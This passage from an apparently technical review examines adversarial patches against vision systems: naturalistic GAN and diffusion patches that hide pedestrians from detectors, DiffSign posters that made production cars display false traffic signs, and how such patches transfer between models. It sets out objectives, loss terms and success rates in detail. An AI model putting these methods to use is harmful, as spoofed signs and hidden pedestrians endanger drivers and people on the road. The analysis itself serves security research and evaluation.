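A low τ keeps the image realistic, and a high τ lets the search find stronger patches. Hu and colleagues made five patches that differed in the largest entry of their latent vectors and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. Detection got worse as the patches looked less natural. They argue that this happens because a detector trained on many photographs has learned to ignore the variations in natural images, and a more natural patch is closer to those variations.

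Their usual setting, τ = 50, is very permissive, since an entry drawn from a standard normal distribution lies beyond ±4 only about once in 16,000 draws. The search behind the main results could therefore go far outside the region where the generator learned to make realistic images.

The choice of picture also affects how strong the patch is. On YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast detector, the dog patch reduced mean average precision (mAP) to 8.7%, and a peacock made in the same way reduced it to 25.2%. Three faces from StyleGAN2, a different GAN trained on anime characters, reduced mAP to between 34.3% and 40.2%. An attacker can choose the subject, but some subjects yield far fewer effective images than others.

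The generator may also be too restrictive for a patch that has to work under varied conditions. When Hu and colleagues applied all their transformations to the dog patch at once, including rotation, shifts, blur and partial occlusion, mAP rose from 8.7% to 63.4%. Including the transformations in the search lowered mAP only to 60.4%. They suggest that the latent space may contain no image that is robust to all the transformations. With a plain grey square and no transformations, the same detector has an mAP of 64.7%, so the patch's pattern seems to have lost most of its effect.

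Ratings of how natural the patches look vary with who runs the survey and how. Hu and colleagues asked 24 people which patches looked natural. Two of their own received votes from 66.7% and 75.0% of participants, and two earlier patches from 8.3% and 50.0%. In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which proposes a rival method, Hu and colleagues' patches received only 14.03% positive votes, compared with 69.29% for the rival's and 99.99% for real images. Participants in that survey first saw examples of what the researchers meant by a naturalistic patch. In both surveys, the researchers' own patches scored higher than the earlier ones, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages.

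### Results on six detectors

Hu and colleagues treated each detector's own output on 288 unpatched test photographs as the correct answer, so every detector scores 100% without a patch, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack. The table gives mAP in per cent. The conspicuous patch comes from earlier work by Thys and colleagues, who optimized its pixels directly against a single YOLO model.

| Detector tested | Grey square | Dog patch made on YOLOv4-tiny | Dog patch made on the detector tested | Conspicuous patch |
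|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7 | 34.7 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2 | 37.8 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5 | 46.8 | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5 | 60.0 | 42.5 | 39.4 |

The grey square alone removes between a quarter and two fifths of the score. The patch made on YOLOv4-tiny has a clear further effect on the other YOLO models but almost none on Faster R-CNN, the only two-stage detector in the test. Patches made on YOLOv3, on YOLOv4 and on three YOLO models together also stayed within about two points of the grey square on Faster R-CNN. The YOLO results show transfer within one family of detectors, which is narrower than transfer to an unknown model.

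The last column shows that looking natural made the patches less effective. The conspicuous patch outperformed every dog patch on every detector, including the dog patches made on the detector under test.

Hu and colleagues also printed the YOLOv4-tiny patch on a T-shirt and filmed its wearer about two metres from the camera, next to a person in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny always detected the person in the ordinary shirt, but detected the wearer in only 23.8% of cases in a laboratory and 44.3% on a balcony. This was a white-box test. It did not include a shirt with an unoptimized dog picture, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the optimized pattern and how much from wearing any large print.

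Patch size matters a great deal for any use on signs. YOLOv4-tiny's average precision fell to 1.6% with the patch scaled to 0.3 relative to the pedestrian. It was 17.3% at 0.2 and still 74.6% at 0.1.

### Objects the patch does not cover

A patch on a T-shirt lies on the object it is meant to hide. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested whether an inconspicuous patch could also hide objects beside it, using both a pretrained generator and the joint training described earlier. They kept the patch in a fixed place in the image and tried to suppress all of YOLOv3's detections.

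On a single street photograph, a conventional, noisy patch removed every detection at 80 × 80 pixels, just under 4% of the image, and left one detection box at 60 × 60 pixels. The researchers made the naturalistic versions with BigGAN, set to generate daisies, and with DCGAN, a smaller GAN they had trained themselves on 1,385 flower photographs.

In the basic search, the flowers grew darker with each pass, and after 7,000 passes the BigGAN patch was completely black. It still stopped YOLOv3 from detecting a person to its left, which suggests that part of the suppression came simply from having a dark square in the picture.

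Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed fresh random values into the latent input during the search. With DCGAN, the patch turned into noise and became less effective. With BigGAN, the flowers stayed visible on a black background, and the patch suppressed the detection of several cars, a cyclist and a bicycle around it. The second varied the patch's brightness and contrast and added slight noise each time before pasting it. This prevented the darkening for both generators, although with DCGAN it slightly raised the detector's confidence in nearby objects. With BigGAN and 10,000 passes, the patch also suppressed the detection of a car that was still detected after the shorter run.

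They also searched for patches meant to work on any photograph and included them in the 45-image test described earlier, where average precision for people was 80.3% without a patch.

| Patch | Average precision, people | Drop beyond the black square |
|---|---|---|
| Black square | 55.2% | |
| Joint training, DCGAN | 46.0% | 9.2 points |
| Search, BigGAN, random values mixed in | 41.8% | 13.4 points |
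| Search, DCGAN, varied brightness | 41.2% | 14.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues' method, daisy | 40.4% | 14.8 points |
| Search, BigGAN, varied brightness (two patches) | 39.3% and 32.0% | 15.9 and 23.2 points |
| Conventional patch | 28.4% | 26.8 points |

All the searched patches did better than the jointly trained one, and the best came close to the conventional patch. But the two BigGAN patches with the same description differ by 7.3 points, so smaller gaps are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The DCGAN patch is a doubtful success because its daisy was no longer recognizable as a flower. The BigGAN patches looked the most natural of those meant to work on any photograph.

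These averages are weak evidence of how the patches affect objects other than people. Before any attack, YOLOv3's average precision on the same images was only 7.9% for cars and 2.2% for bicycles, so a patch could barely lower it. The evidence that a naturalistic patch can hide nearby objects comes mainly from individual photographs, with the patch added digitally. Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not test whether a patch beside a traffic sign could hide the sign.

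### The two GAN methods compared

| | Joint training (PS-GAN) | Latent search (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker trains | A generator and a discriminator, using the attacked model's gradients | Nothing, if a suitable generator is public |
| Cost of one more patch | One pass through the generator, about 0.1 seconds | A new search of up to about 77,000 updates |
| Control of appearance | A seed drawing for each patch | The generator's subjects and the limit τ |
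| Access to the attacked model | Gradients during training only (semi-white-box) | Gradients during every search (white-box) |

The search is the simpler method for making a single patch because other people have already done the resource-intensive training. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used only DCGAN for joint training because training BigGAN would have required too many resources.

Against a production car, the search needs a surrogate, as joint training does. It can also work by querying the detector, because estimating how the detector's scores respond to 120 numbers is far easier than estimating how they respond to 49,152 pixel values. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) takes this approach, searching a GAN's latent space using only the detector's outputs. On five detectors, its patches lowered average precision by 18.4 to 30.8 points more than the next-best black-box attack. The method needs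 the detector's scores, which a car's dashboard does not show.

Ji and colleagues object that natural-looking patches do not fit the surface of a sign. A photograph of a dog, for example, would stand out on a stop sign. PS-GAN's scrawls fit better, and a more recent attack applies a similar idea to latent search. According to Waseda University's announcement, *A paper got accepted!*, Zhuge, Tsuruoka and colleagues (2026) search the latent space of a model trained on graffiti, then refine the patch's placement without access to the detector's internals. The announcement reports an attack success rate of up to 72.8% and an average drop in confidence of 65.8% across digital, simulated and physical tests. It does not define a trial or a success and gives no figure for ordinary graffiti, so it is unclear how much the optimized pattern contributes.

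### Transformers and diffusion models

Newer patch generators replace the GAN with other kinds of network. In *TransPatch*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2022) use a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of its input to one another. They aimed for faster training, which they say earlier work had neglected. They combined the new generator with a smoother loss function and tested it on two pedestrian datasets and one stop-sign dataset, against YOLOv4, SSD and DETR. They report hiding objects from the detectors at rates 20 to 30 percentage points above earlier methods, with 10% of the training time. The paper makes no comparable claim about how natural the patches look.

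Diffusion models rival GANs at producing natural-looking patches. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from images, and it creates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in many steps, often guided by a text prompt. An attacker can search over the starting noise as Hu and colleagues searched over a GAN's latent vector. *Diffusion to Confusion* reports stronger attacks than Hu and colleagues' method on every detector in its comparison, as well as the better naturalness votes mentioned above. The method in *BadPatch* (2024) starts from a picture the attacker supplies, so the attacker is not limited to the classes of a pretrained GAN, and it can give the patch an irregular outline. Both papers study general object detectors, not traffic sign recognition.

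### An appearing attack made from a text prompt

DiffSign, an appearing attack by Ma and colleagues, uses a text-to-image diffusion model to make images that people should take for street art or an advertisement.

The prompt keeps some features of the real sign, such as its shape and colour, and replaces others. In one example, a ghost replaces the word "STOP". The program generates an image, pastes it into a street scene and gives the scene to YOLOv5, the surrogate model. It then adjusts the image generator's starting noise and its encoding of an empty prompt. Calculating exact gradients through every denoising step would take a lot of computation, so Ma and colleagues use an approximation that skips most of the steps.

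The loss is L_s + λ L_d. The detection loss L_d is the average, over the k boxes that best overlap the pasted image, of

max(0, T - c)²

where c is the detector's confidence in the chosen sign and T is the confidence it needs to report one. If T is 0.5, a box with c = 0.3 contributes 0.04, and a box with c = 0.6 contributes nothing. Choosing boxes by overlap stops the search from creating signs in the background. Without this filter, the success rate for the stop sign was only 19.2%. The program also crops the image to the main object once the detector recognizes it.

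The similarity loss L_s uses CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into comparable vectors. The loss is low when the image matches the replaced part of the prompt, for example the ghost. Removing L_s barely changed the success rate (88.6%), but the images then often contained a readable "STOP", which disqualifies them. Removing L_d reduced success to 0.9%, so a sign-like prompt is not enough without the search.

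Like GANs, diffusion models are best at generating the kinds of images they were trained on. DiffSign's basic method succeeded in 82.2% of digital trials for the stop sign but in 14.6% for a Chinese speed limit sign. Starting from a photograph of the real sign and rewriting its description raised the success rate for the speed limit sign to 82.5%.

Ma and colleagues tested transfer in a digital simulation with 1,000 scenes and eight detectors, counting a scene as a success if the detector reported a stop sign. DiffSign succeeded in 82.7% of scenes on average. NDD, an earlier diffusion attack without the word "STOP" in the image, averaged 15.3%, and SIB, which optimizes pixels, averaged 17.0%. SIB succeeded in 98.6% of scenes on its surrogate, YOLOv3, but averaged 5.4% on the other seven detectors. DiffSign averaged 82.8% on the seven detectors that were not used to create it.

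The conspicuous patch in Hu and colleagues' tests transferred well, so SIB's failure does not show that all pixel-optimized patches transfer badly. The two attacks also had different goals, and it may be easier to make several detectors miss a person than to make them all detect the same nonexistent sign. Ma and colleagues did not include a GAN in their comparison, so their results do not show that diffusion models beat GANs on traffic signs.

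The physical tests used a 60 × 60 cm poster of the image, filmed from up to 30 metres away. Here the success rate is the share of video frames in which the detector reports the chosen sign. In sunshine and viewed head-on, the stop sign attack reached 92% on the surrogate YOLOv5, 64% on YOLOv4, 81% on YOLOv11 and 98% to 100% on Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and DETR. The DETR result is hard to reconcile with the 42% measured in the digital simulation. The attack on a 5 km/h sign reached 98% on YOLOv5 and 84% on Faster R-CNN. Across the tested distances and angles, success for the stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night, while the 5 km/h attack stayed above 96% in all lighting.

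The posters fooled people less often than they fooled detectors, but most people did not think they looked ordinary. In a survey of 121 participants, 21% thought a DiffSign image contained a real stop sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. Generating one image took 27 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor, compared with 47 minutes for SIB.

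Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars from leading brands past their posters. Both cars faced the 5 km/h image, and one also faced an image meant to produce a "Children Crossing" warning. The posters stood directly ahead or to the side, and each scenario had ten runs. A run counted as a success if the sign appeared on the dashboard or central display. After every run, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory of earlier signs was clear.

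The overall success rate was 97%, which would fit one failure in 30 runs or two in 60. Ma and colleagues achieved this system-level success, meaning that the driver would see a false sign, without any access to the cars' models. They did not measure whether either car changed speed. They tested this only in a driving simulator, where a simulated car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with NDD or SIB.

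## Why patches transfer between models, and how far

Ma and colleagues made images that worked on two cars whose models they could not access. It is not obvious why two networks with different weights would make the same mistake. Researchers give four overlapping explanations: the models may have learned from the same data, respond to the same features, draw similar boundaries between classes, or attend to the same parts of an image. None of these is settled, and Ji and colleagues write that there is still no widely accepted explanation of why adversarial patterns work at all.

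### Similar gradients and shared training data

Each explanation is in effect a reason why the gradients of two models should point in similar directions. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's score for the correct class with respect to the patch's pixels, and g_t the same gradient for the target. If the attacker takes a small step of size η against g_s, the target's score changes by about

-η (g_s · g_t) = -η ||g_s|| ||g_t|| cos θ

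where θ is the angle between the gradients. For a patch of two pixels with g_s = (3, 4) and g_t = (4, 3), the product g_s · g_t is 24, so the target's score falls almost as fast as the surrogate's, for which the product is 25. With g_t = (4, -3) the product is 0, and the step does nothing to the target. A finished patch is the result of many such steps, and both gradients change along the way.

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that two models trained well on the same data tend to learn similar internal representations even if their weights differ, and more so if their architectures are alike. They call this a lemma but support it with an intuitive argument instead of a proof.

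If the argument is right, most published tests overstate the threat to a car, because an attacker does not have the manufacturer's training images. Jalwana and colleagues found that in nearly all the well-known transfer attacks they listed, the surrogate and the target shared both a training set and a list of classes. In Papernot and colleagues' attack on a GTSRB classifier, the two models shared only the list of classes.

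To measure the effect, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million web images of the kinds of object in ImageNet and trained surrogates on up to 25 classes of these images. They then trained Poursaeed and colleagues' generator to fool the surrogates, and applied its output to three classifiers trained on ImageNet itself. The generator has no discriminator, so it is not a GAN. The table gives the average drop in the three classifiers' accuracy, in percentage points. The last column shows the usual test, in which the surrogates are also trained on ImageNet.

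| Surrogates | Separate data, 2 classes | Separate data, 14 classes | Separate data, 25 classes | Same data, same 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

With 25 classes, sharing the data and the class list adds 4 to 14 points. Shared images don't account for all of this, because the surrogates in the last column also learned 40 times as many classes. In every row, an attacker with only separate data still causes more than half of the accuracy loss in the last column, so shared training data helps transfer but is not necessary for it. However, these attacks changed whole photographs, and both image collections show the same kinds of object. A sign surrogate trained on German crops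 may differ more from a car's model than these surrogates did from their targets.

The drop also grew with the number of classes the surrogates learned. With three surrogates, it rose from 33.6 points for two classes to 53.9 for 25. Jalwana and colleagues suggest that a classifier with few classes can rely on features that have little meaning and that other models do not use. By the same reasoning, a surrogate that only separates stop signs from everything else would be a poor substitute for a full TSR model.

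They also tested the role of decision boundaries, the surfaces in image space where a classifier's output changes from one class to another. They took an image, altered it towards a second class and repeatedly halved the alteration until they had two similar images on either side of the boundary, which the target labelled differently. Training the surrogates on 10,000 of these images per class made the attack 5.1 points stronger. Training on blends of two photographs instead made it 3.5 points stronger and took ten times as many images. Copying the target's boundary more closely therefore improves a surrogate, but the gain is small and the method needs queries to the target. The result also does not show that independently trained models have similar boundaries.

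### Shared features and architecture

Two models can have similar features because they share a component. *Beyond Crash* (2026), a study of patches that steer driving models off course, tests transfer between two versions of a model that differ in their later layers but use the same type of image network, ResNet-34. The patch worked about as well on the second version as it does when the attacker knows the weights. This test is closer to a firmware update, the case the paper addresses, than to an attack on a car from an unknown manufacturer.

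For ordinary image classifiers, *IAP* (2025) reports that the transfer of its nearly invisible patches depended on how similar the surrogate and target architectures were and on their relative sizes. The early results on traffic signs came from similar pairs of models. *DARTS* (2018) describes attacks made on one convolutional sign classifier and tested on another, with success rates of 97.71% and 96.68% for two kinds of altered sign. An attack succeeded if the second classifier reported the attacker's chosen class. Each figure is for the best-performing sign, so the rates show how well transfer can work rather than how well it usually does.

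### Overfitting to the surrogate, and how a generator might prevent it

Even when two models have much in common, a patch can exploit what they don't share. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, using patches shaped like spectacle frames. (They are a different group from the one behind AdvGAN.) A face recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and treats two photographs as the same person if their lists are close enough. In an impersonation attack, the patch has to make the attacker's photograph match that of a chosen person.

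Optimizing the pixels directly produced two signs of overfitting. First, patches transferred better when the search began from the chosen person's face than when it began from the attacker's own face, although both fooled the surrogate every time. Second, as the limit on how far each pixel could change was raised, success on the other models increased until the limit reached about 40 grey levels out of 255, then fell.

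Their remedy is the latent search that Hu and colleagues used for T-shirts. The attacker optimizes the latent vector of StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on faces, and pastes onto the photograph only the part of the generated face that glasses would cover. The patch consists of facial features, such as eyebrows and the skin around the eyes. All face recognition models have to respond to such features, so the surrogate's response should better predict the target's.

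The table gives the share of image pairs for which impersonation succeeded when Xiao, Gao and colleagues made the patches on ArcFace. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services. The pasted photograph, used as the baseline, shows the chosen person's own eye region without any optimization.

| Model tested | Pasted photograph | Pixel search | Pixel search, better start | Latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
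| ArcFace (surrogate) | 47.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CosFace | 37.0% | 36.8% | 49.8% | 58.3% |
| FaceNet | 30.0% | 27.3% | 34.3% | 46.3% |
| Face++ | 24.3% | 19.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Aliyun | 9.0% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 17.0% |

On all four unseen models, the ordinary pixel search did no better than the pasted photograph, even though it fooled the surrogate every time. The latent search beat the photograph by 8 to 21 points. The advantage was larger when the patch only had to stop a model from recognizing the wearer. In that test, success rose from 29.8% to 61.0% on CosFace and from 16.3% to 79.8% on Face++. The one exception was impersonation patches made on FaceNet, where the pixel search with the better start usually matched or beat the latent search on the higher-quality set of photographs.

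The benefit depended on what the GAN had been trained to generate. With a StyleGAN2 trained on cars, patches still fooled ArcFace in 98.5% of cases but CosFace in only 9.5% and FaceNet in 10.8%, far worse than the pixel search. With an untrained StyleGAN2, the search rarely fooled even the surrogate. Restricting the patch therefore helps it transfer only if the restriction leaves features relevant to the recognition task. The restriction must also allow enough variation for the attack to succeed, since searching the generator's basic latent space instead of a larger internal one cut success on the surrogate from 100% to 41.8%.

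For traffic signs, this counts against using a general-purpose generator, because the dogs and flowers it produces are about as unrelated to a speed limit sign as a car is to a face. Sign-like features would be a closer match, and Ma and colleagues' DiffSign, whose images keep a stop sign's colour and shape, transferred much better than the pixel-based attack they compared it with. But a patch with more real sign features is more likely to become a fake sign that also misleads people. The face experiments are similarly ambiguous, since an impersonation patch may transfer partly because it really does resemble the other person.

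Jalwana and colleagues found a related effect without a GAN: a generator with about half as many parameters lowered the targets' accuracy by 20.5 points, compared with 13.9 for the full-sized one. The smaller generator also worked better with random inputs than when trained to produce a single pattern, which lowered accuracy by only 14.3 points. They suspect that a single pattern overfits the surrogate.

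The idea that a generative prior improves transfer is well supported for faces but remains a hypothesis for traffic signs. No published traffic sign study appears to have made a GAN patch and a pixel-by-pixel patch on the same surrogate, with the same size and position, and tested both on models that played no part in making them. Liu and colleagues compared PS-GAN with two pixel-based methods, but only on the model the patches were made for. DiffSign uses a diffusion model, and the pixel-based patch it was compared with was made on a different surrogate. Hu and colleagues' results on pedestrians suggest the opposite, since the conspicuous patch beat their GAN patches on every detector.

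### Several surrogates at once

Another way to avoid overfitting is to make one patch fool several surrogates, as Brown and colleagues did with four classifiers. A weakness that only one of them has then contributes little. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, apply the idea to detectors with a method called AdvAD, which looks for the patch p that minimizes

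Σ_m α_m L_m(x, p)

L_m is the loss on surrogate m and falls as that detector becomes less confident, and α_m is the surrogate's weight. AdvAD updates the weights during the search:

α_m ← α_m - η L_m

and then normalizes them. Suppose two detectors start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.8 and 0.2. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.42 and 0.48, or 0.47 and 0.53 after normalization. The detector that the patch has not yet fooled thus loses weight. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues want to keep one stubborn model from dominating the search, though an attacker who needs every model to fail might prefer the opposite rule.

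In practice the rule hardly matters. Without it, mAP under attack was 0.10 to 0.39 points higher on the three detectors tested. Using more than one surrogate has a clearer effect. The table gives their results for different combinations, measured as mAP on a general photograph collection (MS-COCO). Lower mAP means a stronger attack. AdvPatch is an earlier patch made using YOLOv5 alone.

| Detector tested | White patch | AdvPatch | AdvAD, made on the other two detectors | AdvAD, made on all three |
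|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.8 | 25.2 | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| SSD | 52.1 | 37.5 | 32.1 | 30.7 |

The fourth column is the real test of transfer, because it shows each detector's score against a patch made without that detector. All three score well below their white-patch results, so the pattern itself transfers. Leaving a detector out when making the patch weakens the attack on it by 1.4 to 5.3 points. The two-surrogate AdvAD patch is 5.4 points stronger than the single-surrogate AdvPatch on SSD but no stronger on Faster R-CNN. The two methods also differ in other respects, so the gain on SSD may not come entirely from the second surrogate.

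Zhu, Zhou and colleagues include a rival patch called NPAP in their tests, which is probably Hu and colleagues' GAN patch. It left mAP at 39.8 on Faster R-CNN and 45.7 on SSD, making it a stronger attack than a white patch but weaker than AdvPatch. They made NPAP on a small YOLOv4 model and AdvPatch on a small YOLOv5, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the GAN. These tests use everyday objects from general photograph collections. The paper also illustrates examples in simulated and real street scenes but gives no success rates for them.

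### Attacking what the models attend to

An attacker can also look for what the surrogates have in common before designing the pattern. If different networks base their decision on the same part of a sign, changes there should affect all of them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition*, build this into the objective of their Targeted Attention Attack (TAA):

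min over δ of λ || A * δ || + E[ J(f(x + A * δ), t) ]

Here δ is a pattern added to the sign, f is the classifier, t is the class the attacker wants, and J is a loss that falls as f becomes more confident in t. The attacker takes A, an attention map with values between 0 and 1, from a separate network. Even a large change in δ has almost no effect at a pixel where A is 0.05, so the search concentrates on pixels where A is high.

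One test of the TAA attack applied patterns made on American signs from the LISA dataset to German signs from GTSRB, using the same classifier. A trial succeeds if the classifier reads the clean sign correctly and gives the attacker's class for the altered one. For stop signs turned into a 45 limit, TAA succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 53.8% for RP2, the earlier sticker attack. For pedestrian crossing signs, which look quite different in the two countries, TAA succeeded in 36.7% and RP2 in 18.3%. On American signs, TAA had succeeded in at least 99.1% of trials for both sign types.

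This is transfer to new images, not to a new model, and it shows how much a pattern can depend on the sign's appearance. Yang and colleagues also tested transfer to three other classifiers, and TAA beat RP2 in most cases. But these classifiers were close variants of the original, with an added layer or a different activation function.

*Public-attention-based Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues, 2023) describes Public Attention Attacks (PAA), which combine the attention patterns of two or three surrogate models to compute a pattern for attacking another model. In experiments with four trained sign recognition models, success on the target rose with the number of surrogates. This agrees with Jalwana and colleagues' figures, but the experiments don't separate the effect of attention from the effect of using more models.

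AdvAD and TAA optimize the pattern directly, without a GAN, and Chi and colleagues mention none in their summary of PAA.

### PS-GAN's transfer table

PS-GAN uses a GAN, and Liu and colleagues published a full table of its transfer between seven GTSRB classifiers. VY and VGG16 each appear in three versions: standard, with a different activation function (leaky ReLU or tanh), and trained on separate images (marked "2"). The seventh model is a ResNet. Rows show the model tested, and columns show the model used to train the generator. The figures are percentage accuracies under attack, so lower means a stronger attack.

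| Model tested | Patch made on VY | On VGG16 | On VY lrelu | On VGG16 tanh | On VY 2 | On VGG16 2 | On ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VY | 12.5 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| VGG16 | 25.0 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| VY lrelu | 37.5 | 15.6 | 7.8 | 32.8 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| VGG16 tanh | 12.5 | 37.5 | 23.4 | 34.4 | 25.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 |
| VY 2 | 15.6 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
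| VGG16 2 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 31.4 | 26.6 |
| ResNet | 37.5 | 34.4 | 26.6 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 21.9 | 34.4 |

Accuracy averages 23.7% when the generator had access to the tested model in training and 20.4% when it did not. Patches made on other models did at least as well as a model's own, and on six of the seven models they did slightly better on average. The most striking case is VY, whose accuracy was 12.5% under its own patches and 1.6% under those made on VGG16.

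An attack with full access should normally be stronger than a transferred one, but the diagonal does not show the strongest possible attack on each model. The 12.5% for VY comes from the version of PS-GAN with the strict appearance constraint, and under the looser one VY's own patches left the model at 1.5%. A transferred patch can therefore beat the diagonal result without being exceptional.

Most of the variation in the table comes from the model tested. Averaged over all seven kinds of patch, accuracy ranges from 5% for VY to 31% for the ResNet. Averaged over all seven tested models, it ranges only from 17% for patches made on the ResNet to 25% for those made on VY. VY is a weak target that almost any patch fools. Liu and colleagues instead attribute VGG16's success against VY to its greater capacity, meaning its more complicated structure, which they think produces stronger patches. The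 ResNet's results fit this explanation, but VGG16's own do not, because its patches left an average accuracy of 20.3% on the six other models, the same as patches from the leaky-ReLU version of VY.

Similar architecture does not explain the pattern either. The three VY models averaged 15.6% accuracy against patches made on another VY model and 9.2% against patches made on VGG16 models. The VGG16 models averaged 31.8% against patches from their own family and 25.1% against patches from VY models. If shared architecture were the main cause of transfer, accuracy should be lower against patches from the same family.

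The separately trained versions test whether transfer depends on shared training images. VGG16's patches left its counterpart at 31.3%, almost the same as the 31.4% from the counterpart's own patches. VY's patches left its counterpart at 15.6%, against 14.1% from the counterpart's own. Sharing training images seems to matter little here. But both halves of the data come from GTSRB, with the same sign designs, tight crops and German roads. Unless the split also kept all the images of each physical sign together, both models were trained on nearly identical pictures. All seven models have far more in common with each other than any of them would have with the network in a car.

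For traffic signs, Liu and colleagues describe a single attention network, a retrained VGG16, which computes a map for each image. The patch's position therefore also appears to depend on the image and not on the classifier under attack. If those maps mark the part of the sign that all the classifiers depend on, some of the apparent transfer of the pattern comes from putting a patch in an effective place. Covering the same place with the unaltered drawing lowered VY's accuracy by only 3.9 points, so position alone cannot explain the attack on VY. The paper doesn't report this figure for the other six models, or their accuracy without a patch. The 37.5% in some cells could therefore represent anything from a strong effect of the pattern to a modest one on a model that was already poor at the task.

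Liu and colleagues report no transfer results for the pixel-based methods, so the table cannot show whether the GAN made the patches more transferable. They also do not report repeated training runs, so the table cannot show how much two generators trained on the same model would differ.

Liu and colleagues say they used 640 random test inputs, but 47 of the 49 figures fit multiples of 1/64, as their main results do, which suggests only 64 images per cell. VY's 1.6% and 12.5% would then be one image and eight images. With 64 images, a true accuracy of 25% would often be measured as anything from about 14% to 36%, so the differences between most single cells mean little. The overall averages are more reliable and support the finding that PS-GAN patches transfer well among GTSRB classifiers.

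### Edge patches and weak baselines

Transfer was less uniform in a later study of sign classifiers. Ji and colleagues tested TSEP-Attack, their edge-patch method without a discriminator, on 53 classes of Chinese signs and four architectures: GTSRB-CNN, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50. For each source model, they took ten altered images per class that had already fooled it and ran them through all four models. Models other than the source misclassified up to 74.0% of these images, but images made on the ResNets or MobileNetV3 rarely fooled GTSRB-CNN.

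The 74.0% counts only patches that fooled their source model, so it measures something narrower than PS-GAN's table does. If 80% of patches fool their source and 74% of those also fool the target, only 59% of all patches fool both models. An attacker can freely test patches on the surrogate and discard the failures, so 74% is a fair figure for an attacker who does this. However, it is the best result among several pairs of models.

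Ji and colleagues suggest that GTSRB-CNN resisted patches made on the other models because its architecture differs from theirs. This can be only part of the reason, since patches made on GTSRB-CNN fooled the other three despite the same difference. In a test with printed images photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, the patches that had transferred best from GTSRB-CNN fooled GTSRB-CNN itself in 78.3% of cases, MobileNetV3 in 43.3%, ResNet18 in 46.7% and ResNet50 in 51.7%. All four models classified every unaltered print correctly. The test did not include a plain border of the same width, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the pattern.

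GTSRB-CNN is probably close to the model that Liu and colleagues call VY. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) describes GTSRB-CNN as Yadav's later implementation of a multi-scale network, and Liu and colleagues cite the same code for VY. If so, the same design was the easiest target in one study and the hardest to reach by transfer in the other. The studies used different signs, and one placed patches where attention was highest while the other kept them to the rim. How well a patch transfers thus depends on the combination of patch, data and models, so a transfer rate from one study is a poor guide to the rate in another.

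The 2024 paper's version of GTSRB-CNN has 16.6 million parameters, more than ResNet18's 11.2 million, so VY is not a small network. Its weakness as a target is more likely to come from its shallow design or its training than from its size.

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner argue that researchers have tested sign attacks on too few models. Papers that introduce new methods usually report results on LISA-CNN or GTSRB-CNN, two classifiers that date from the 2017 sticker attack. To find out whether these two are typical, Pavlitska and her colleagues trained them, a third established sign classifier and five general-purpose networks on American and German signs. They then attacked each model with full access to it, once with an inconspicuous pattern and once with a visible one. The general-purpose networks were much less vulnerable, and MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 resisted both kinds of attack.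 On the German data, attacks that worked on the established classifiers often failed on the general-purpose networks.

Accuracy on clean images does not reveal this weakness. On German signs, LISA-CNN reached 98.1%, GTSRB-CNN 98.9% and ResNet18 99.2%. The training data also mattered. When the camera moved towards a printed stop sign with the visible pattern, LISA-CNN predicted the attacker's class 100% of the time when trained on the American signs and 39.1% when trained on the larger German set.

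These tests cover only a few signs and do not measure transfer, and Ji and colleagues' results do not fully agree with them. With full access, TSEP-Attack reached 92.0% on MobileNetV3 and 84.1% on GTSRB-CNN, so the established classifier was harder to fool. The critique still applies directly to transfer studies. If the target would fail under almost any patch, as VY seems to, a high success rate is little evidence of what the surrogate contributed. Wang, Xie and colleagues reduce this risk in their study of commercial systems by averaging each older attack's transfer results over six target models.

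## From image file to printed sign

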